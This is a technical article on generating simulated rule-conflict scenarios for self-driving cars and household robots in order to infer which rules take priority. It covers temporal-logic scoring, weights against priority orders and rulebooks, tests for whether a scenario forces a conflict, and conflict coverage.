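# Generating rule-conflict scenarios in simulation to learn which rules take priority

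## Rules, priorities and the purpose of simulated dilemmas

A self-driving car or a household robot must follow many rules at once, and sometimes no available action satisfies all of them. To learn which rules take priority, researchers simulate situations where rules must conflict, collect choices or judgements about those situations, and infer a ranking of the rules. The method draws on vehicle testing, formal logic and research on robots that follow human norms.

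A real rule conflict occurred in Austin, Texas, when a scooter rider in the bike lane fell onto the road in front of a Waymo driverless car. The car swerved into the lane on its left, almost crossing to the oncoming side. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) open *ScenicRules*, their work on testing driving systems, with this incident. They interpret the swerve as showing that avoiding the rider took priority over staying in the lane, because the car could not do both.

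That finding about the car is real but narrow. It holds only if the car had no third option, such as stopping in the lane, so a formal test for forced conflicts has to come before any inference. It covers one pair of rules and doesn't show how far out of its lane the car would have gone. It also depends on the observer's list of rules. Chang and colleagues describe a second car, a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to get round a large puddle, as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. An observer whose list included "avoid surfaces with poor grip" could interpret the same swerve as a safety measure.

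The vocabulary for such cases is fairly settled in driving research. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, call the vehicle under study the ego. A trajectory is a path through the map as a function of time, and a scenario is a map together with the other road users, their starting positions and their movements. The ego can usually take several trajectories through one scenario, and the information comes from comparing them. In research on household robots, a room replaces the map, and researchers tend to speak of norms rather than rules.

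### Rules that a computer can score

"Keep your lane" is too vague for a program to check. Researchers therefore write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a row of discrete steps. In it, G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, F φ that it holds at some step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use LTL for the norms of a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. With ¬ for "not", their norm against interrupting people comes down, for one person, to

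G (¬talk U ¬talking)

or in words: at every step, the robot stays quiet until the person is not talking. Traffic law fits the same mould. A survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), gives the example of a car that must eventually stop before the intersection if the light is red.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to real-valued quantities over stretches of time. If v(t) is the ego's speed in km/h, a limit of 45 km/h during a drive from time 0 to time T becomes

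G[0,T] (v(t) < 45)

which means that the speed stays below 45 at every moment of the drive. Under its standard reading an LTL formula is simply true or false of a trajectory. An STL formula also has a robustness, a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The calculation starts from the margin at each moment, here 45 − v(t). "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval and "eventually" takes the largest. A car that peaks at 40 km/h therefore has a robustness of +5, and a car that peaks at 51 has −6.

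Only negative robustness values matter for ranking violations. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) set the violation score to zero when a trajectory's robustness is non-negative and otherwise to the size of the shortfall, so the two cars score 0 and 6. Other choices are equally legitimate. Chang and colleagues square the peak excess, which gives 36 instead of 6. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the peak excess. They argue against a 0-or-1 score because a car that has to speed for a more important reason would then gain nothing by doing so only briefly.

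The choice of measure can change which violation counts as worse. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h, and one car does 51 km/h for 4 seconds while another does 48 km/h for 20 seconds. The first is worse by peak excess (6 against 3), but the second is worse by time (20 against 4) and by the product of the two (60 against 24). Halder and colleagues have the same problem with lane keeping. The robustness of "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a car that drifts out and returns gets the same number as one that drifts equally far and stays there. They add a term for duration to correct this. When Chang and colleagues judged compliance with the rule about the correct side of the road by the car's centre point instead of its whole outline, 69 of their preferences between pairs of trajectories changed, even though the priorities stayed the same.

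### Weights, priority orders and rulebooks

The oldest way to combine the scores of different rules is to give each rule a weight. A trajectory's total is then w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where each v is a violation score and each w a weight, and the best trajectory is the one with the lowest total. Kasenberg and Scheutz give their robot a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for keeping humans from injury. Each time step in which the robot suspends a norm adds that norm's weight to the total. Leaving aside the discount on later steps, suspending the injury norm for one step adds as much as suspending the self-damage norm for 200.

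A total priority order ranks trajectories by the highest rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words. Any violation of a higher rule is therefore worse than any amount of violation of lower rules, so the rules need no weights. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) applies this order to rules that a trajectory either passes or fails. Three rules give eight ranks, and a trajectory that satisfies only the top rule comes fourth, ahead of one that satisfies only the other two. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the scheme slightly by letting several rules share a level.

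Censi and colleagues invented rulebooks at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that may be partial, meaning some pairs of rules are unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does. When the order is total, this definition is equivalent to the dictionary comparison.

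An invented version of the scooter case shows how weights, a priority order and a rulebook differ. The ego vehicle should stay 1.5 metres from the fallen rider, should not cross the solid line, and should not brake harder than 3 m/s². The weights are 5 per metre of missing clearance, 4 per metre over the line and 0.5 per m/s² of excess braking. The priority order puts clearance first, then the line, then braking. The rulebook puts clearance above the other two but does not rank those two against each other.

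| Trajectory | Clearance missing (m) | Over the line (m) | Excess braking (m/s²) | Weighted total | Place by weights | Place by priority order | Place by rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 3.0 | 1st | 3rd | Below both others |
| Brake and edge over | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2nd | 1st | Joint top, unranked against swerving |
| Swerve | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.0 | 3rd | 2nd | Joint top, unranked against edging over |

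Stopping in the lane ranks first under weights, because 20 centimetres of missing clearance adds little to the weighted total. Under the priority order, the same 20 centimetres puts it last, however much the other two trajectories violate the line rule. The rulebook also places it last but doesn't rank the other two against each other. Its maintainers can settle that by adding the missing priority, a step Censi and colleagues call refinement. Edging over comes first if the line rule is placed above the braking rule, and the swerve comes first if braking is placed above the line. The ranking also depends on how violations are scored. If the rules only pass or fail, as in the scheme of Veer and colleagues, the same priority order puts the swerve ahead of edging over, since the swerve breaks one rule and edging over breaks two.

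Each representation has a known weakness. Halder and colleagues observe that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are laborious to tune, partly because the scores come in different units. Priority orders let a tiny difference on a higher rule override a large one on a lower rule. In an example from the same paper, a trajectory with scores of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2 because of the 0.001 difference on the higher rule. Halder and colleagues respond by sorting scores into coarse levels, which would make that pair tie on the higher rule. The lowest level contains only exact compliance, though, so the 20 centimetres in the table would still count. Rulebooks can leave some choices undecided. Helou and colleagues applied one to 1,682 pairs of trajectories and could not determine the better trajectory in 118 of them, mostly because the rulebook did not rank clearance on the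 left against clearance on the right.

Weights can also reproduce some priority orders. Veer and colleagues prove that a weighted reward reproduces a total order over pass-or-fail rules if each step up the ranking multiplies the reward for satisfying a rule by some number greater than two. In the table, raising the clearance weight from 5 to 25 brings the total for braking in lane to 7.0 and gives the same ranking as the priority order. Weights cannot, in general, reproduce a priority order over finely graded scores. If weights fitted to a set of choices rise steeply, the choices may still follow a priority order.

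### Why everyday behaviour reveals little

Suppose the rider had fallen 60 metres ahead, and the ego had slowed gently and stopped in its lane with room to spare. Every violation score would then be zero. Under the rulebook definition, this trajectory is at least as good as any other, whatever the priorities, because it does no worse on any rule. Its weighted total is also zero for any choice of weights. Three rules have six possible total orders, and this behaviour is consistent with all six, so repeated observations of it would eliminate none of them. A trajectory that breaks a rule can also be uninformative if it does no worse than its alternatives on any rule.

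In the forced version, by contrast, suppose the ego follows some total order over the three rules in the table and picks from those three trajectories. A swerve is then consistent with three of the six possible orders, braking in lane with two, and edging over with only one, which ranks clearance first, then the line, then braking.

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, prove a similar result about weights inside a single formula. For example, a formula might require a signal to lie between 0 and 5 on at least one of steps 3, 4 and 5. If the signal's values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2, the margins are −1, 1 and 2. With a positive weight on each step, the weighted robustness is the largest of −w₃, w₄ and 2w₅. Only −w₃ is negative, so it is never the largest, and w₃ has no effect on this signal's score. Comparing this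 signal with another can therefore give information about w₃ only if w₃ affects the other signal's score. Karagulle and colleagues use the result to shrink the fitting problem, but it also implies that a parameter that never affects a comparison stays unknown no matter how many comparisons someone collects.

Kasenberg and Scheutz write that human norms conflict often in everyday life, which is probably true of mild conflicts. People interrupt each other to be helpful all the time, and drivers cross lane markings to pass parked vans. Severe conflicts, such as a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting another car, are rarely recorded, and nobody can stage a real trial. Helou and colleagues make this argument for simulation. Human demonstrations are more realistic but hard to get for rare or dangerous situations, whereas a simulator can produce several trajectories through the same scenario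 for people to compare. They chose their 92 scenarios to bring out trade-offs between rules. The ego vehicle broke four rules on average, and only about 4% of the trajectories broke none. The drawback is that viewers find speed and comfort hard to judge from a simulation.

### From scenarios to priorities

To learn priorities this way, researchers first check that each scenario forces a conflict between rules. They then list the conflicts that a set of rules allows and measure how many of them their scenarios contain. They generate scenarios set on roads or in simulated homes, using templates, automated search or a language model, and select those that best distinguish between candidate priority orders. People or machines make choices or judgements about the scenarios, and a fitting method turns their answers into weights or an order. The remaining questions are whether the scenarios are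 realistic and whether the mix of scenarios has skewed the result.

Few studies do all of this, and many of the methods come from work with other goals. Halder and colleagues and Veer and colleagues build planners that start from a priority order and search for the best trajectory under it. Xiao and colleagues also fix the priorities in advance, and fail a recorded trajectory if their controller can find a less violating one. Learning instead infers the priorities from preferred trajectories. Researchers who study a language model by giving it dilemmas do infer priorities, but those priorities describe that model and may differ from the ones people would want a car or a robot to follow.

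Of these, vehicle testing is the easiest to confuse with the search for dilemmas. Chang and colleagues use falsification, an automated search for scenario parameters that make a driving system break its rules. In one of their scenarios, the test vehicle drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In one run the test vehicle fails to yield and collides, and in another it swerves, leaves the drivable area and ends up on the wrong side of the road. Across their everyday scenarios without pedestrians, a learned driving policy broke at least one rule in 96.9% of runs, and a simple rule-based planner did so in 76.6%. The search did not give the two systems identical parameters, but the gap suggests that some of the learned policy's violations came from poor driving when it could have obeyed every rule.

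## Testing whether a scenario forces a conflict

A violation is evidence about priorities only if the ego could not have avoided breaking some rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz borrow a definition of this situation from Lou Goble's work on deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Two acts φ and ψ conflict when both are obligatory and they are not possible together:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

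The symbol O means "it is obligatory that", ◇ means "it is possible that", and ∧ means "and". The obligations come from the list of rules. The last term is harder to check, because what a car can do depends on its brakes, the width of the road and when the scenario starts.

Some rules can never be satisfied together. If one rule requires a speed above 50 km/h and another requires a speed below 45 km/h, a scenario that sets them against each other only reveals a drafting error. Software can detect this before anyone builds a scenario. *STLSat* (2026) explains that a satisfiability checker for STL can return either a sample signal that meets every requirement or an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of requirements that contradict each other. But a sample signal may be impossible for a car to produce from its starting position, so each scenario still needs its own test.

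### The two-part test

Let θ stand for the scenario parameters, such as the pedestrian's distance, and u for everything the ego does with its pedals and steering during the scenario, within the vehicle's physical limits. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the robustness of the two rules. The scenario forces a conflict if each rule is satisfiable alone,

max over u of ρ₁(θ, u) ≥ 0 and max over u of ρ₂(θ, u) ≥ 0,

while the two are not satisfiable together,

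max over u of min(ρ₁(θ, u), ρ₂(θ, u)) < 0.

The ego may use different controls for each rule when the rules are tested separately, but the joint condition requires the same controls for both. It uses a minimum because STL defines the robustness of "rule 1 and rule 2" as the smaller of the two robustness values. Changing a rule's units from metres to centimetres can change the size of the result but not its sign, so the test avoids the unit problem that makes weights hard to tune.

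It is easy to check the joint condition and forget the separate ones. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must get past the 25-metre mark on two axes within 2 seconds and then stay there. Even at full acceleration, it reaches only 23.5 metres on one axis and 21.5 on the other. The robot's physical limits make the rule impossible to satisfy, even without a second rule. A scenario like this would pass the joint condition alongside any other rule, but it would not help us learn which rule takes priority.

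Three rules can also conflict when no two of them do. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a car in a partly blocked lane that must yield to an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep its distance from obstacles. The car could yield and keep its distance by crossing the line, yield and stay on its side by moving close to a parked car, or obey the other two rules by staying where it is. Each pair of rules is then compatible, so a search limited to pairs would miss the conflict.

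### Bad driving and forced violations

In the notation above, falsification finds a single u with negative robustness, but a scenario forces a conflict only if every u has negative robustness. According to the literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), most of the studies it covers did not consider whether the vehicle could have avoided the failure.

Testers who consider whether a collision was avoidable often rely on a rule of thumb. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at some sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of lateral space or enough room ahead to stop with 1.5 metres to spare when braking at 6.5 m/s². About 40% of the collisions in one setup were avoidable by that standard. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead requires that the camera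 and the laser sensor both detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames. A crash could easily be avoidable by one standard but not the other.

Neither standard separates dilemmas from bad driving. If nobody could have avoided the collision, the scenario fails the test because the no-collision rule could not be satisfied even on its own. An avoidable collision may be the result of bad driving, but it may also be a dilemma, since the 5 metres of lateral space might lie in the oncoming lane. The avoidability check in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) is still useful for discarding unavoidable collisions, such as those in which another car left its course and drove at the ego.

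### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane and stands still. The rules are "no collision" and "stay in lane". Braking at 8 m/s², the car stops in 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres. To pass the pedestrian it must move 1.2 metres sideways. At a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² this takes √(2 × 1.2 / 5) = 0.69 seconds, and the car covers 10.4 metres in that time.

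If the pedestrian appears more than 14.1 metres ahead, braking satisfies both rules. Below 10.4 metres, the car hits the pedestrian whatever it does. Between those distances, the car can avoid the pedestrian only by leaving its lane, so the rules conflict. The test does not measure how serious the conflict is. A car that brakes in its lane hits the pedestrian at 1 m/s if they appear 14 metres ahead and at 7 m/s if they appear 11 metres ahead.

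The band is less than 4 metres deep, and it moves when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Nearest distance that forces a conflict (m) | Farthest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Braking at 9 m/s² | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 17.9 | 21.6 |
| Braking while steering, with total acceleration of 8 m/s² | 8.9 | 14.1 |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| Speed of 10 m/s | None | None |

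The braking figure in the second row is the limit Wu and Lyu set for their simulated car. With those brakes, a pedestrian 13 metres ahead no longer forces a conflict. The last row follows because stopping distance rises with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during a swerve rises only in proportion to it. Below about 11 m/s (40 km/h), braking always needs less room than swerving, so this conflict cannot occur at any distance.

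Reaction time shifts the whole range of distances at which a scenario forces a conflict. With a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, someone driving a simulator live is certain to collide, while someone comparing recorded trajectories afterwards faces a dilemma.

The example also assumes that the brakes and steering act instantly and that the road is dry. At the end of the sidestep the car is still moving sideways at about 3.5 m/s, and it needs more road to straighten out. The conflict also depends on the lane being narrow. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so the sidestep takes it over the line. In a 4.5-metre lane it would have 1.35 metres on each side and could obey both rules.

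### Proving that there is no way out

One trajectory that satisfies both rules shows that a scenario is not a dilemma. Showing that no such trajectory exists is much harder, and the available methods differ in what they prove.

If the simulated world has finitely many states and actions, a program can account for every possible plan. Kasenberg and Scheutz convert each norm into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress on it, combine the automata with a model of the household, and describe how to compute the highest probability with which any plan obeys all the norms. If that probability is zero, every plan breaks at least one norm with probability 1. The calculation must then be repeated for each norm alone, because a norm may be impossible to obey even without the others. For example, their vacuum robot has a norm to keep every room clean at all times, which is impossible because a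 person keeps making messes. The method considers only the actions in the model, assumes that the probabilities of their outcomes are known, and takes time exponential in the number of norms.

Cars move continuously, so *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) divides time into steps and writes the rules and the car's dynamics as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables, such as speed, can take any value in a range and others can only be 0 or 1. The 0-or-1 variables let the program express the smallest of several numbers, which is needed to calculate robustness. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, no controller in that model can obey all the rules.

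The solver can then isolate an irreducibly inconsistent subset, a group of constraints that has no solution but becomes solvable if any one is removed. Tracing these constraints back to the rules shows which rules clash. In one example, the ego and another car start from rest on crossing roads, each 1 metre from the crossing point, and the other car accelerates at 2 m/s². One rule forbids the cars from both being within half a metre of the crossing point at the same time, and the other keeps the ego's acceleration between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². Using steps of 0.2 seconds, Ghosh and colleagues find no solution and trace the failure to these two rules.

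An inconsistent subset can also consist of one rule plus the laws of motion, as with Malik's robot. Even a subset that includes constraints from two rules may contain only the parts that apply at certain moments, so researchers still need to solve for each whole rule separately.

Dividing time into steps can also hide violations that happen between samples. Ghosh and colleagues report that lowering the ego's minimum acceleration to 0.68 m/s² resolves the clash. But by exact calculation, the other car leaves the box after 1.225 seconds, while an ego accelerating at 0.68 m/s² or more enters it after 1.213 seconds at the latest. The cars share the box for about a hundredth of a second, between the samples at 1.2 and 1.4 seconds. Malik found the same kind of error when he reimplemented the method. A robot that had to stay beyond a line came 5 millimetres short of it between samples. In his drone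 tests, most of the trajectories from such programs broke the rule in continuous time.

Checking an "always" rule only at the sampled times is too lenient and can hide a real conflict. Checking an "eventually" rule this way is too strict, and so is holding the controls constant during each step. Either can create a false conflict. A sensible precaution is to check whether the conflict remains with shorter steps and slightly looser rules.

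Wu and Lyu's method also measures the size of a conflict. They let a plan fall short of each negotiable rule by some amount and find the smallest possible total shortfall. The rules can all be satisfied together exactly when this total is zero. The total does not show which rule matters more. In one of their simulations, an out-of-control vehicle approaches the ego vehicle from behind at a red light. The plan with the smallest total shortfall barely enters the emergency lane, while a plan chosen by weighing collision risk goes further in.

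Reachability analysis is better suited to proving that a real vehicle cannot avoid breaking a rule. It starts from the car's possible initial states, computes every state the car could reach one time step later, removes those that break a rule, and repeats. Computing these sets exactly is impractical, so *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) computes sets that are slightly too large. If an oversized set is empty, the exact set is also empty, so no trajectory obeys the rules. The paper lists detecting conflicting specifications as one use of the method. The method also runs faster when the car has fewer rule-abiding options, which suits a search for dilemmas.

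Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, remove rule-breaking states while computing the set of states a car can reach, instead of checking the rules afterwards. They model the car as a moving point, with limits chosen so that the computed set encloses every compliant trajectory the real car could drive. A non-empty set doesn't prove that the real car can comply, because it may contain only states that the car cannot reach. To show that each rule can be satisfied alone, researchers need an actual trajectory or a method that guarantees one exists. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, use a different form of reachability analysis to verify that vehicles can satisfy a specification at a simulated T-intersection.

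The result also depends on how the analysis predicts other road users' movements. Lercher and Althoff allow either the most likely trajectory for each road user or a set of possible movements. With a set, an empty result may mean only that no plan is safe against every movement in the set. A test for forced conflicts should use the movements that actually occur in the scenario, or it will label some situations as dilemmas only because the prediction was cautious.

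Whether a scenario forces a conflict also depends on when it starts. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) defines time-to-comply as the last moment at which a car can leave its planned trajectory and still obey the rules, and estimates it from a few extreme manoeuvres, including full braking and full steering. If the pedestrian in the example appears 30 metres ahead and the car drives on at 15 m/s, the last chance to stop in time comes after 1.06 seconds and the last chance to swerve after 1.31 seconds. The conflict exists only between those moments. A scenario that starts at 30 metres therefore doesn't force a conflict, even if a driver who reacts slowly later ends up in one.

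The easiest check is to run a strong planner and see whether it fails. Failure is evidence of a conflict but not proof, because many planners sample trajectories at random and can miss a solution. Lercher and Althoff note that these planners are typically guaranteed to find a solution only as the number of samples tends to infinity. If one random trajectory in 10,000 obeys both rules, 10,000 independent samples will miss every such trajectory 37% of the time. Irani Liu and Althoff add that a common family of these planners does worse when the solution space is narrow, as it is when a scenario is close to forcing a conflict.

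Malik's own method has a similar limit. It can certify in about a millisecond that a specification is feasible, under assumptions about the controller, but a specification it fails to certify may still be feasible. For example, Malik shows that it can reject a starting state from which standing still would satisfy every rule. Such fast checks are useful for discarding scenarios that are not dilemmas, and reachability analysis can then test the rest.

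### When the agent cannot tell

An agent in a simulation usually can't inspect the whole scenario, though the designer can. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) defines a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which every course of action the agent immediately knows of breaks some moral requirement. A course that satisfies every requirement may or may not exist. The agent can settle this only by finding one or by searching every possible plan, and an exhaustive search is rarely feasible.

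The paper's example adapts the trolley problem. A train with failed brakes will hit five workers unless the driver diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. The driver has about ten seconds, and the cab may be full of buttons and levers with unknown effects, one of which might stop the train.

Thinking through more plans only takes time, but trying the levers can make things worse or destroy an available solution. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that some harmless experiments may still be obligatory, such as shouting and waving at the workers. They also want the agent to stop searching while it still has time to carry out the least bad plan it has found. An agent that skips the search and treats a solvable case as a dilemma will certainly break a requirement.

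If the driver diverts the train after three seconds, the choice may reflect a priority between the two outcomes, or a judgement that it was too dangerous to keep looking for other options. Researchers can isolate the priority by telling participants which actions are available and giving them time to think. If they want to know how an agent behaves under pressure, they should leave the uncertainty in and record what the agent knew and tried.

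If the designer overlooks a way to obey both rules, a participant's choice can be labelled with the opposite priority. Suppose the pedestrian is 13 metres ahead and the designer assumes that the car brakes at 8 m/s². Participants see the scene up to the moment the pedestrian appears, then choose between braking in lane and swerving across the line. The designer believes that braking ends in a collision, so a participant who brakes seems to rank lane-keeping above the pedestrian's safety. But if the car can brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 12.5 metres and breaks neither rule. A participant who knows this may choose to brake even though they rank the pedestrian's safety first.

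*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that learn what a person wants while mistaken about which options the person had. In one example, a shopper picks a pack of peanuts, and the robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could see both an expensive, flashy pack and a cheaper one with more peanuts in dull packaging. The effects of such mistakes vary, and in the most extreme case the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the person's true preferences. More data would not fix the braking example, because every participant who knew about the better brakes would add another wrong label.

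Designers can lower the risk by choosing scenarios well inside the band. For a car travelling at 15 m/s with no reaction time, a pedestrian 11.5 metres ahead forces the conflict whether the car brakes at 8 or 9 m/s², and also if it brakes while steering.

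## Listing the possible conflicts and measuring coverage

A scenario that forces a conflict gives evidence only about the rules in that conflict. Ranking a whole list of rules therefore requires working out which conflicts the list allows and what share of them the scenarios contain. This share is the conflict coverage of the scenario set.

### A conflict matrix for five rules

The following five rules simplify some of the 19 that Chang and colleagues formalised:

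- Collision: the ego hits no other road user.
- Correct side: the ego never enters the side of the road meant for oncoming traffic.
- Lane: the ego never leaves the lane it starts in.
- Speed limit: the ego never exceeds the limit.
- Goal: the ego reaches its destination by a set time.

The five rules form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. In the matrix, "easy" means a designer can force the conflict on an ordinary two-way road by changing distances, speeds, deadlines or the position of the goal. "Some contexts" means the conflict also needs a particular layout or unusual traffic.

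| | Correct side | Lane | Speed limit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Some contexts | Easy | Some contexts | Some contexts |
| Correct side | | Impossible | Impossible | Some contexts |
| Lane | | | Impossible | Easy |
| Speed limit | | | | Easy |

Three pairs are easy, four need a particular context and three can never conflict.

The collision rule conflicts with the lane rule when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 15 m/s, as in the earlier example. The lane rule conflicts with the goal if the destination is in the next lane. The speed limit conflicts with the goal if the ego car has 60 seconds to reach a destination 1 km away on a 50 km/h road, since it would have to average 60 km/h.

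The lane and correct-side rules cannot conflict because a car that stays in a lane on the correct side obeys both. The speed limit cannot conflict with either of them. If a car stays in its lane but breaks the limit, it can follow the same path with its speed capped at the limit, which takes no more grip, and obey both rules. This assumes that the limit stays the same along the road. If it drops just before a bend, the car may not have enough grip to brake and corner at once, and the pair then belongs under "some contexts".

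Most of the context-dependent pairs conflict when something blocks the option that would satisfy both rules. The collision and correct-side rules conflict only if a wall or a row of parked cars stops the ego from swerving the other way. The correct-side and goal rules conflict if a broken-down lorry blocks the only lane on the ego's side and there is a wall beside it. The collision and goal rules conflict if people fill a narrow street until after the deadline.

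Collision and speed limit are the hardest pair to bring into conflict. Suppose a lorry closes in from behind without braking. The ego vehicle can escape by accelerating past the limit, but on an open road it can also pull out of its lane, which breaks neither rule in the pair. The two rules conflict only where there is no room to pull out, as in a single-lane tunnel. On the open road, the same lorry creates a three-way conflict between collision, lane and speed limit, like the earlier one with the ambulance.

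### How fast the lists grow

The 14 rules of Helou and colleagues form 91 pairs and 364 triples, and the 19 rules of Chang and colleagues form 171 pairs and 969 triples. Some of these pairs are impossible in the same way as lane and correct side. For example, a car that keeps its required distance from pedestrians on the road cannot also hit one.

The number of possible rankings grows much faster than the number of rule pairs. Helou and colleagues bound the number of rulebooks over n rules by 3 to the power n(n−1)/2, because each pair has three possible relations: the first rule ranks higher, the second does, or neither does. The bound is 59,049 for five rules and about 2.6 × 10⁴³ for 14. It is loose because it includes circular rankings, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Five rules have only 4,231 partial orders. Chang and colleagues put the number for 19 rules at more than 10³⁵.

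These figures are a good argument against trying every ranking, but they overstate the work of building scenarios, because the relation between the rules in each of the 171 pairs is enough to determine the whole order. The harder problem is that an order may not be the right model.

### When three rules add information

Suppose rules A, B and C have weights of 4, 3 and 2, and every violation has a score of 1. An agent that must break either A or B breaks B, because 3 is less than 4. If it must choose between C and either of the other rules, it breaks C. An agent with the strict priority order A, B, C makes the same choices, so no amount of data from these pairs can distinguish the two models.

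The weights and the strict order lead to different choices when the agent must break either A alone or both B and C. B and C have a combined weight of 5, more than A's, so an agent using the weights breaks A, while one following the strict order breaks B and C. This test doesn't always distinguish weights from a strict order, because an agent with weights of 6, 3 and 2 would also break B and C. Chang and colleagues use weights that agree with the strict order to score how badly a car has broken a rulebook. Each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, which gives 4, 2 and 1 for three ranked rules, so A outweighs the other two combined.

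The three-way conflict with the lorry would not distinguish the two models, because the ego needs to break only one rule and both models predict that it will break the lowest-priority one. A plan to "cover every triple" therefore has to specify whether it means three-way conflicts, in which breaking any one rule is enough, or two-against-one choices. Each set of three rules has three possible two-against-one choices, so the five driving rules have 30. Most sets of rules allow fewer, because setting A against B and C requires A to conflict with each of them. According to the matrix, at most 15 of the 30 are possible.

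Pairs of rules can separate the models if the violations vary in size. If A is broken only half as badly, its penalty is 2, against 3 for B, so the weighted agent now breaks A while the strict agent still breaks B. Helou and colleagues found a real case like this, in which one trajectory passed much too close to a vehicle on the right and another strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Their rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, yet all 14 annotators preferred the trajectory that strayed slightly.

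### What each coverage criterion misses

The table applies five coverage criteria to the five rules, with two levels of severity for each violation (slight and serious) and three types of road (town street, country road and motorway).

| Criterion | Number to cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every feasible pair | 7 | Severity, context, and whether violations add up |
| Every pair at each severity | 28 | Priorities that change with context |
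| Every pair on each road type | 19 | Trade-offs between slight and serious violations |
| Every feasible triple | 7 three-way conflicts, up to 15 two-against-one choices | Severity, context, and conflicts among four or more rules |
| Distinct combinations of violated rules | 23 | Whether the ego had to break them |

The road-type figure is 19 instead of 21 because a motorway's central barrier prevents both conflicts about the correct side. Three of the ten triples cannot form a new three-way conflict because they contain both the lane rule and the correct-side rule, and a car that obeys the lane rule also obeys the correct-side rule.

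Some evidence suggests that the right priority order depends on context. When Chang and colleagues tuned a separate order for each scenario, agreement with human preferences rose from about 81% to 86%. Part of that rise is probably automatic, since separate orders have more freedom to fit the data, but one of their cases is persuasive. Several pedestrians walk close to the ego vehicle, and the default order favours an evasive manoeuvre to restore the required distance. Most annotators wanted the vehicle to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

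Counting combinations of violated rules requires only a log of what the car did, but the count depends on the driving system as well as the scenarios. Chang and colleagues report 350 distinct combinations for a learned driving policy and 291 for a rule-based planner on the same everyday scenarios with pedestrians. The difference came from the driving system, and the extra 59 combinations may be worthless for learning which rules take priority.

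Conflicts among four rules can also arise in ordinary situations, such as when a pedestrian stands in the lane for ten seconds. The ego vehicle can wait and arrive late, wait and then speed, drive around the pedestrian, or hit the pedestrian, and each option breaks a different rule. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, combines up to five traffic rules in one test case.

### Covering arrays

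Software testers have a similar problem with settings that might interact. Trying every combination is usually impractical, so they use t-way combinatorial testing, which requires every combination of values for any t settings to appear in at least one test. A table of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a word processor with five font settings. These have 72 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair of values from different settings.

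The saving grows quickly. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, show six tests that cover every pair of values for ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 combinations. In general, N tests are enough for k switches if

k ≤ C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N rounded up. For 19 switches the minimum is eight tests.

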